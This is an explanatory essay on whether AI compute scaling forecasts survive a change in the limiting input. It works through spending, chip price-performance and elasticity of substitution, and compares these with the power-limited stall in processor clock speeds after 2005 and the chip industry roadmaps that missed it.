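# Do AI Scaling Forecasts Hold When the Limiting Input Changes?

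## How scaling extrapolations work and what a binding constraint is

Scaling forecasts of artificial intelligence extrapolate past growth in the inputs to AI development, mainly computing power, training data and better algorithms, to predict what later systems will cost and be able to do. *AI in 2030*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, describes the method as looking at how a quantity has grown, asking why, and assuming that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. The study projected in 2025 that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the computation of the largest models at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 3,000 times for the same year. Most of that gap comes from the assumed growth rate, since growing fourfold every year for five years multiplies a quantity by 1,024, and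 growing fivefold every year multiplies it by 3,125.

Each of these growth rates comes from a period in which some inputs were scarce and others were fairly easy to buy. Epoch AI found that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and chips, electricity or human-written text could run short sooner. The dates that companies and governments plan around depend on whether a forecast fitted before such a change still holds after it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In its model, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long software tasks then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the plain trend line.

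### Trend lines and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 update) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months and grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

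On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then too steep to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and forecasters extrapolate by extending the line. This method has worked fairly well over short spans. According to *AI in 2030*, extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

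Scaling laws are one reason to care about the line. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute. The error is measured on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of text. The part of the error that training can remove shrinks by a similar proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, provided that the model and its data grow together. The inference from lower error to useful work has weaker support. According to the figures in *AI in 2030*, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation between models' scores (an R² of 0.45) on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions.

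People who say that scaling is "hitting a wall" may mean one of three things: the scaling law itself is breaking down, the law holds but performance on real tasks disappoints, or both hold up but the next tenfold increase is harder to pay for, power or supply with data. *AI in 2030* finds little public evidence for the first two and calls the third "compelling", but it doesn't expect any of these obstacles to stop the trend before 2030.

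Another input is algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given result with less compute. Estimates of it usually include the gains from better training data. Researchers combine the two inputs into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If new methods halve the compute needed for a result, the same training compute gives twice as much effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though alternative assumptions give anything from no fall to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

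So with training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute might be growing tenfold, thirtyfold or fiftyfold. The definition also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes for some of the most important methods.

### What training compute is made of

Training compute has a simple accounting identity in money terms:

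training compute = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is how much computation one dollar buys. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. The agreement is a little lucky, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. The chip figure also describes the peak speed of all AI chips sold, which may differ from the speed a frontier training run gets from its chips.

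The same total has a physical form:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Speed is the chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, utilisation is the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice, and duration is the length of the run. The two identities agree because spending equals chips times duration times the price of running one chip for one second, and price-performance equals speed times utilisation divided by that price. A shortage of chips can therefore appear as fewer chips in the physical form, or as a higher price per second of chip time in the money form, which lowers price-performance even though no chip is slower.

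Epoch AI measured the physical factors behind the growth in compute for large training runs since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and speed per chip by 1.41. Utilisation may also have grown by a factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable estimates. The three main factors multiply to about 3.6, or 4.0 with utilisation, while training compute measured directly grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. The product is lower because the data for different factors have gaps in different places.

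Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the slope of the total on a log chart is the sum of the factors' slopes. Each factor's share of the growth is therefore its slope divided by the total slope. In these figures, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. When the total is instead expressed in terms of money, spending accounts for about three quarters of the slope.

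Compute can grow at a steady rate while the contributions of spending and price-performance change, so a straight line on a log chart can hide those changes. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent annual growth in price-performance is an average over two very different periods. Price-performance grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. For compute to grow fivefold a year throughout, spending would have had to grow about 4.7-fold a year in the first period but only 2.5-fold in the second (ignoring the delay between buying chips and training on them).

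### Binding constraints

An accounting identity is true whatever happens, so it doesn't help predict which factor will run short or how far the others can substitute for it. Economists use a production function for that, which is a rule for how much output a set of inputs yields.

In the strictest one, output equals the scarcest input:

output = min(K, L)

Here K and L are amounts of two inputs, each measured by the output it can support. If K is electricity and L is chips, more chips add nothing once all the available electricity is in use. Electricity is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose scarcity currently limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs alone adds little. A teaching calculator from Stanford University applies this rule to the supply of AI computing. By default, chip production grows 45 percent a year, network capacity 35 percent, memory bandwidth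 28 percent and energy 15 percent, so usable supply grows 15 percent. If energy growth rises to 50 percent, memory bandwidth becomes the limit and supply grows 28 percent. The rates are illustrative, and the calculator is labeled a toy on its own page.

It also takes a shortcut that matters for forecasting, picking the input with the smallest growth rate instead of the smallest amount, as the strict rule does. An input can grow slowly for years without limiting anything if there is enough slack. In 2025 a single frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the installed capacity of leading AI chips, according to *AI in 2030*. That capacity was growing 2.3 times a year, while training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. If those rates continued and runs stayed the same length, one run would need every such chip in the world after roughly five to seven years. Until then, the slower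 growth of the chip stock would not affect the training trend. Afterward, training compute could grow no faster than the stock. In practice the limit would come much earlier, since nobody can take over all the chips. A lasting change of this kind in a trend's growth rate is a regime change, and it can't be predicted from earlier data on the trend alone, however many years the data cover.

The other textbook case lets inputs stand in for one another. It carries the names of the economists Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

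output = K^a × L^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. If K stops growing, output grows more slowly, by an amount that depends on a. Enough extra L can always make up the difference, so neither input is ever strictly binding in this model. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with an exponent of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts a more recent model by Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.45 on the compute that researchers use and 0.55 on their labour. If both inputs have been growing at the same rate and compute then stops growing, output growth falls by a fifth under the first set of exponents and by nearly half under the second.

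Both functions are special cases of a more general one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of the inputs. The elasticity σ measures how readily a producer substitutes one for the other. When the relative price of L rises by 1 percent, a cost-minimising producer raises the ratio of K to L by σ percent. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the minimum of the two inputs, and at σ = 1 it is Cobb-Douglas. The table shows the output when one of two equally weighted inputs grows from 1 and the other stays at 1.

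| Elasticity σ | One input grows 10-fold | One input grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements and the fixed input limits output, to exactly 2 in the second row. If both inputs grow but at different rates, output eventually grows at the rate of the slower one, as it does under the strict minimum, but the transition is more gradual. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and output has no upper limit.

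Which side AI research falls on is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how four AI companies divided their resources between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, which are rough because Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures and assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year.

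A later model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), treats the many tasks of AI research as complements, with σ at 0.61. Tadepalli uses it to study when AI could speed up its own development without more chips or staff. In the model, long-run progress depends on the slower of two improvements: how many of the tasks AI can do, and how much work it gets from each unit of compute on the tasks it already does. The second was slower in 80 percent of the simulations. The binding constraint here is a rate of improvement rather than the supply of a physical input.

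The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A finished data centre with too little power is close to the strict minimum. Given a few years, its owner can install chips that do more work per watt, build somewhere else, or train across several sites, which turns the hard limit into an expense. Disagreement about the supply limits of 2026 is partly about how quickly such adjustments can happen.

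### A change of slope, worked through

In the *Trends in AI* figures, spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, so compute grows about fivefold. Suppose investors lose patience and spending growth drops to a factor of 1.2 a year, while chips keep improving at the same rate. The 1.2 is only an assumption, and actual spending shows no such slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

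| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending, per year | 3.5× | 1.2× |
| Growth in price-performance, per year | 1.49× | 1.49× |
| Growth in training compute, per year | about 5× | about 1.8× |
| Doubling time of training compute | about 5 months | about 14 months |
| Growth in training compute over four years | about 625× | about 10× |

Compute would still grow by nearly 80 percent a year, which is fast by the standards of most industries, but a forecaster who kept the old slope would overestimate it by a factor of about 60 after four years. The 625-fold increase would take eleven years instead of four.

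The uncertainty in price-performance matters little by comparison. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, which, with the slowdown included, gives 7-fold to 16-fold growth over the four years. The assumption that chips would keep improving despite the slowdown is shakier. If customers stopped raising their budgets, chipmakers might cut prices, which would partly offset the slowdown, or cut research, which would make it worse later.

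### Three meanings of "survive"

In this example, the price-performance trend continues unchanged, but the training compute trend does not. Whether "the trend" held after the constraint changed therefore depends on which trend one means. It could be the trend in a single component (such as chip speed or the length of training runs), in a total input (such as training compute), or in what AI systems can do.

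Training compute can stay on trend even if one of its inputs stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Developers have economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, because a rival who starts later has better chips and methods. If the trend continued, runs would reach that length around 2027. At the growth rates measured since 2018, and leaving utilisation aside, training compute would grow about 2.4 times a year instead of 3.6 if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips they use 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7. Someone who had extrapolated the length of runs would then be wrong, but someone who had extrapolated training compute would still be right, though not for the reasons they gave.

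The link between total input and capability is harder to pin down, and much of the disagreement about AI forecasts is about this link. Whitfill and colleagues assume it is tight. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, here 50 percent. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, with growth measured in logarithms. Algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows, so if compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too. If the spending slowdown described above applied to experiments as well as training, the time horizon's logarithmic growth rate would fall to about 35 percent of its old value, and its doubling time would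 lengthen from the historical seven months to about twenty.

Their evidence is that time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, on logarithmic scales, within two model families whose methods stayed the same while model size varied. The fit levels off somewhat at the top, and they do not call it decisive. The result also depends on the assumption that compute, not human or AI labour, limits research. If σ is well above 1, capability growth should slow less than they project when compute growth slows.

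Capability can also grow faster than the trend predicts. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. METR tentatively credited about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments,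 and that allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half. If so, a good part of what looks like capability outgrowing its inputs comes from growth in research compute, an input that a chart of training compute leaves out.

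## Processor clock speeds and the power limit, 1974–2007

Processor clock speed is the best-documented earlier case of a computing trend whose limiting input changed. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) lists 100 MHz (100 million steps a second) for 1991, 2 GHz (2 billion) for 2001 and 3.8 GHz for 2005, a 38-fold rise in fourteen years. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, observed that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2022 reached 5.8 GHz in short bursts, only about one and a half times the 2005 figure.

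Power was the input that ran short. A chip turns its electricity into heat, and a fan and metal heat sink can remove only so much of it at a price computer buyers accept. Engineers had understood the physics since the 1970s, and some were publishing quantitative warnings by 1999, but in 2005 the industry's official projections still showed clock speeds rising to 73 GHz.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every dimension and lower its voltage in the same proportion. A transistor is a switch, and a working chip spends power on filling its switches and wires with charge and emptying them again:

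power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) describes one generation of manufacturing technology, in which every length shrinks to 0.7 of its old value. A transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, falls to 0.7 because the charged surfaces have half the area but are only 0.7 times as far apart. The switching delay also falls to 0.7, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast.

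If the voltage also falls to 0.7, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, again about half. Since each transistor uses half the power in half the area, the power density (the heat per square centimetre) doesn't change. This is called Dennard scaling. It meant that each generation could have twice the transistors and a 43 percent faster clock with no more heat. The last column of the table shows how much this depends on the voltage.

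| After one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× |
| Power density | 1× | 2× |

Real chips never followed the first column for long. Borkar found that Intel's clock speeds had doubled each generation, partly because designers had also cut the number of logic gates that a signal passes through in one clock cycle. Voltages had fallen more slowly than the theory requires. *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, gives the historical figures: each generation, voltage had fallen to 0.85 of its old value and frequency had doubled. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or almost exactly 1. Each transistor therefore used about as much power as its predecessor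 in half the area, so power density doubled every generation.

The rise in clock speeds in the 1990s therefore depended on growing power budgets as well as on smaller transistors. Early microprocessors used so little power that their consumption could grow for years without becoming a constraint.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on. Designers who lower the supply voltage therefore have to lower the threshold too, or the chip slows down. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a small subthreshold current, which grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The steepness of that exponential depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. Dennard and colleagues noted this in their 1974 paper,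 writing that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

In Borkar's figures, leakage at 30°C rises tenfold for every 80-millivolt cut in threshold voltage. He started from a threshold of 450 millivolts and assumed a 15 percent cut each generation. Over three generations, the threshold falls by 174 millivolts and leakage rises about 150-fold, or roughly fivefold per generation. The total width of the transistors on a chip also grows by half each generation, but the lower supply voltage roughly offsets this. Leakage power for the whole chip therefore grows about fivefold per generation, while switching power on a chip of fixed size stays constant under Dennard scaling. If leakage power starts at 1 percent of switching power, it exceeds switching power after three generations. Leakage also increases with temperature, so the heat it produces causes more leakage.

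Designers could keep the threshold voltage constant, but then the supply voltage had to stay high too. According to Keast, the drop in supply voltage from 5 volts to 1 volt had by itself cut power 25-fold. The 2006 projection was a drop from 1 volt to 0.5 over the next fifteen years, which would cut power fourfold.

Chipmakers did find a remedy for another kind of leakage, which passed through the insulating layer between the transistor's control electrode and the silicon. The layer had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Chipmakers had been looking since the mid-1990s for materials that would let them make it thicker without losing control of the transistor, and Intel shipped the first chips with such materials in 2007. Rusu reports that the new materials reduced this leakage more than 25-fold in one of the two types of transistor on a chip and 1,000-fold in the other. They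 could also cut the leakage through a switched-off transistor more than fivefold, if designers used the whole gain to do so. Borkar projected that leakage through switched-off transistors would grow by about that much in one generation.

### The clock speeds that the industry forecast

In December 2000, Intel announced an experimental transistor that it said would allow processors with 400 million transistors and a 10 GHz clock within five to ten years. Two months later, Intel executive Gelsinger (2001) predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, an address to a leading circuits conference, that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform a trillion operations a second.

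Intel's previous long-range forecast, made by Gelsinger and colleagues in 1989, extrapolated twenty years of data to predict that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and a clock speed of more than 250 MHz. Young's list has 42 million transistors and 2 GHz for 2001, so the forecast was about right on transistors and far too low on speed. The 2001 forecast was too high on speed. A chip in Young's list passed a billion transistors in 2005, five years earlier than forecast, but no commercial processor of 2010 ran much above 5 GHz.

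The industry published its joint projections in the roadmap, which had a new edition every two years. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) reproduces the clock speeds from the 2001 edition, whose design group he chaired. Later figures come from the ITRS *Executive Summary* of 2005 and of 2007. All figures are in GHz.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | | |
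| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | | 73.1 | 12.4 |
| 2022 | | | 14.3 |

The roadmap's short-range forecasts were fairly accurate at first. Design & Reuse (2001) reported in July that processors were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had forecast for 2001.

The 2001 edition even predicted a slowdown, though for a reason unrelated to heat. Clock speeds had doubled each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers divided the work into shorter steps, which gave another factor of 1.4. Engineers measure the length of a step in standard gate delays. A step had shrunk from 32 gate delays to 26 within a generation, and the 2001 ITRS put the practical minimum at about 14 to 16. Once steps reached 16 gate delays, clock speeds could rise only as fast as transistors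 improved, at about 17 percent a year.

Four years later, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) lowered the assumed minimum from 16 gate delays to 12. That change makes the clock a third faster, and the projected speed for 2010 rose by almost exactly that much between the two editions. In *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several scaling parameters.

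By then clock speeds had stopped following the roadmap. The roadmap's 2005 edition gives 5.2 GHz for that year, when Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. *CPU clock speed*, which compares the fastest chips from each manufacturing process, notes that the speed gains from the 90-nanometre generation came late. Intel and AMD were still releasing faster chips on the old 130-nanometre process long after the new one had arrived.

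The 2007 edition restarted the projection at 4.7 GHz, about half the previous edition's figure for that year. It limited clock speed growth to a factor of 1.25 per generation, or about 8 percent a year. The stated reason was that the maximum power for a processor had settled at around 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. A footnote in the 2007 *Executive Summary* gives 200 watts as the most that would be affordable. The projection for 2020 fell from 73 GHz to 12 GHz. The lower starting point accounts for a factor of two, and the lower growth rate for a factor of three. The 14.3 GHz projected for 2022 was still too high, at about two and a half times the speed Intel's fastest desktop chip reached that year.

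### The warnings

In 1999 Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, projected that if clock speeds, chip sizes and voltages all stayed on trend, a chip's power consumption would rise from 100 watts that year to about 2,000 watts in 2010. If the voltage stopped falling, it would reach roughly 10,000 watts. Chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. He concluded that, on these trends, power would become the main limit on performance.

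He mainly proposed keeping chips small and continuing to lower the voltage, and he estimated that a chip 15 millimetres across could stay near 100 watts. He questioned whether cutting delay by 30 percent each generation still made sense as the industry's main goal and suggested a target that also included energy, but he did not conclude that clock speeds would stop rising.

Fred Pollack, also at Intel, made the same point in a 1999 conference talk, with a widely reproduced chart showing the power density of chips rising past that of a hot plate toward that of a nuclear reactor. Pollack's rule, named after him, describes diminishing returns in processor design. As Gelsinger reports it, a new design delivers 1.4 times the performance of its predecessor on the same manufacturing process but takes up twice the area. Making a single processor more complex was therefore becoming an inefficient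 way to use transistors and power.

In his 2001 address, Gelsinger showed that if the trend continued, power consumption would become "prohibitively large for any practical application" by 2008, and he said that business as usual would not work. His remedies included putting several processors on one chip. Yet he closed by forecasting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk unless he expected the remedies to free enough power for clock speeds to keep rising as well.

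Neither the 2001 nor the 2005 edition of the ITRS adjusted its table of clock speeds for the power problem it projected. The 2001 edition calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by 2016. The 2005 edition put the excess at nearly fourfold by 2020. Much of that improvement seems to come from an assumption about cooling, since the package limit at the end of the forecast period rose from 50 watts per square centimetre to 200.

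Kahng's slides include a much lower projection, from a 2000 update to the roadmap, for a scenario "w/o innovation", meaning without design improvements beyond smaller transistors. Clocks double every four years until 2005 and every six years afterwards, reaching 1.7 GHz in 2005 and 3.4 GHz in 2011. The 2005 figure is less than half the speed of what Intel was selling that year, but the 2011 figure is close to the speed of a good desktop processor at the time. The projection was too low for the last years of rapid growth but much nearer to the eventual level than any edition in the table.

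### Did the industry see the limit coming?

An informal online inquiry in 2013 used a comparison of roadmap editions and emails to industry insiders to examine the 2007 revision. It considered whether earlier editions had failed to predict the limit or had set ambitious targets until missing them became inevitable. It concluded that people in the industry knew the limitations well long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around them.

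Some of the evidence the inquiry cites is older than the roadmaps, including Dennard's 1974 remark and guidelines he published with two colleagues in 1995. The three explained why the threshold voltage could not scale and expected leakage to cause no great trouble through 2004, the last year the guidelines covered. A standard circuit design textbook warned in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming the dominant concern and that no new technology was in sight to relieve it.

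Most of the replies to the emails explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question about forecasting. He declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts, and added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) This is one person's recollection years later, and he had helped to start the trend, so it can't show what the roadmap committees believed. But it fits the history available to forecasters in 2001. Gelsinger describes an earlier stall in clock speeds, in the mid-1980s, which ended when chipmakers moved to CMOS, the kind of circuit they still use. According to the 2007 ITRS, an older technology, bipolar transistors, had also run into a power crisis and disappeared. A new kind of circuit had replaced a struggling one twice, so an expert wasn't foolish to expect it to happen again.

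The original documents support the inquiry's finding that the physics was known, but they correct one point. The inquiry's author was puzzled that the roadmap did not list power among its reasons for slower clock growth until 2007. The 2001 edition leaves power off that list, but a passage on power management in the same chapter says that packages could not keep supporting the historical growth in voltage and frequency. The limit was therefore known by 2001, but the model that produced the roadmap's clock speeds did not yet include it.

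The timing was also easier to work out than the inquiry suggests. Borkar's path from 100 watts in 1999 to 2,000 in 2010 is a rise of 31 percent a year. On that path, power reaches 200 watts, which he thought a realistic ceiling for a large chip, in 2001 or 2002. Clock speeds stalled about three years later. This was a reasonable forecast from multiplying four trends together, but it gives only the date when something had to change. Power depends on chip size, voltage, clock speed and the share of transistors active at once, and Borkar expected designers to contain it mainly by limiting chip size. The 1999 roadmap had made a similar mistake about different problems, mainly leakage through the insulating layer. It warned that they could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date forward to 2003. Problems did arise at about that time, but transistors kept shrinking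 and clock speeds stopped rising.

### Targets or predictions?

One defence of the roadmap is that its numbers were targets rather than predictions. It was meant to tell suppliers of materials and equipment what chipmakers would need, and committees marked in red any requirement that had no known solution. Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" among the tensions in producing the roadmap. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) says that the need to meet set targets for performance and leakage drove the 2007 edition's transistor projections.

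The 2001 transistor tables support this reading. The committee wanted transistors to keep getting 17 percent faster each year and calculated what that would require. In its table, the threshold voltage of a high-performance transistor falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, and leakage rises 1,000-fold by 2016. A transistor with a threshold that close to zero barely switches off, so the table makes more sense as a statement of what the goal would require than as a forecast of commercial products.

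The defence is weaker for the clock speeds. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" for the next fifteen years. A target for 2020 may be deliberately ambitious, but the 2005 edition gave 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, which was wrong for Intel's processors. When the committee cut the growth rate in 2007, it cited the recent slowing of clock speeds as one reason, as people do when they revise a forecast. It seems fair to treat the distant figures as goals and the near ones as forecasting errors. Either way, anyone who planned a product or software around the table would have gone wrong, because it had no separate row for what the committee thought likely.

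### What continued and what took over

How much work a processor gets through is another product of factors:

instructions per second = number of cores × instructions per clock step × clock speed

Until the early 2000s, almost every chip had one core, which is a complete processing unit. After 2005, clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Transistors kept getting smaller, so designers had more of them each generation. They could no longer use the extra transistors to raise clock speeds, so they used them to add cores.

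Extra cores save power because a core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. In the ideal case given in the 2001 ITRS, two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage do the same work as one fast core for a quarter of the switching power. In practice, leakage had ended large voltage cuts. If the voltage can drop by only 15 percent, the saving is 28 percent, and if it can't drop at all, there is no saving. Pollack's rule was the other argument for more cores. Doubling the area of one core makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while adding a second copy of the old core can double the output if the work can be split.

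A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order. For decades, the speed of a single thread rose with the clock without programmers having to do anything. After 2005 it improved much more slowly, through more instructions per clock step. Extra cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster. The 2001 roadmap forecast that the number of cores would double every generation, but Intel's mainstream desktop chips went from two cores in 2005 to four by 2007 and then stayed at four until 2017.

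Graphics processors (GPUs) were better placed, because drawing an image means doing the same arithmetic on many independent points. Their designers had always used transistors to build many small, slow units. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculations, which later included training neural networks. A year later AMD sold a 625 MHz graphics card that could perform a trillion operations a second, two years before the date in Gelsinger's forecast. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, about 1,900 times as many as the 2001 processor in Young's list, but runs at about the same clock speed, just under 2 GHz.

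## Whether broad technology trends outlast their components

The amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing when clock speeds stalled. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already described this as the normal course of technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar rose at an accelerating rate through all five, doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

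In Kurzweil's account, each kind of hardware follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits. Another kind then takes over, and overall growth stays exponential. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016), a paper on computing for genome research, describes long trends in chips and hard drives the same way, as a "superposition of multiple S-curve trajectories". Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

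An S-curve does not guarantee that a replacement will be ready in time. Kurzweil expects one because of feedback. In his model, computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This produces exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only because he also assumes that spending on computation grows exponentially, so a shortage of money would slow it even if engineers never ran out of ideas.

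Kurzweil preferred speed per dollar to transistor counts because it reflects every kind of improvement. But a broad measure can keep rising in more ways than a narrow one, and someone who chooses a measure in hindsight can choose one that kept rising. In 2001, clock speeds, transistor counts and speed per dollar were all rising exponentially. By 2010, clock speeds no longer were, and an author writing then would have known to leave them out.

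Kurzweil did name his measure and dates in advance. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. In Epoch AI's data, $1,000 spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought about 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Adjusted for inflation since 2001, that is about 300 times too few, a level his formula predicted for 2016. The units don't match exactly, since his "calculation" is one signal between simulated neurons, but no reasonable conversion closes the gap. His forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected one to reach the same speed by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did in 2012. Bigger budgets may have made up for slower progress per dollar.

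### The long record of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the personal computers of 2006. The cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion over that period. Nordhaus had to combine several measures of speed into one index, because early machines could only add and later ones ran flight simulators. To check the index, a colleague timed a modern PC on plain additions and multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the index.

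Nordhaus found a break in the trend in computing costs around 1944, so the series isn't one long exponential. Before then, the cost of computing fell by about 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Kurzweil's doubling every three years implies a 10,000-fold gain in speed per dollar between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus's rates imply about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. Selection may explain part of the difference, since famous machines tend to be ones that were ahead of their time.

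A new kind of hardware evidently doesn't guarantee any particular pace of growth. Mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators and relays succeeded one another without producing rapid growth. The slowest period of growth after World War II, from 1975 to 1985, came soon after the microprocessor arrived, and Nordhaus could not explain it.

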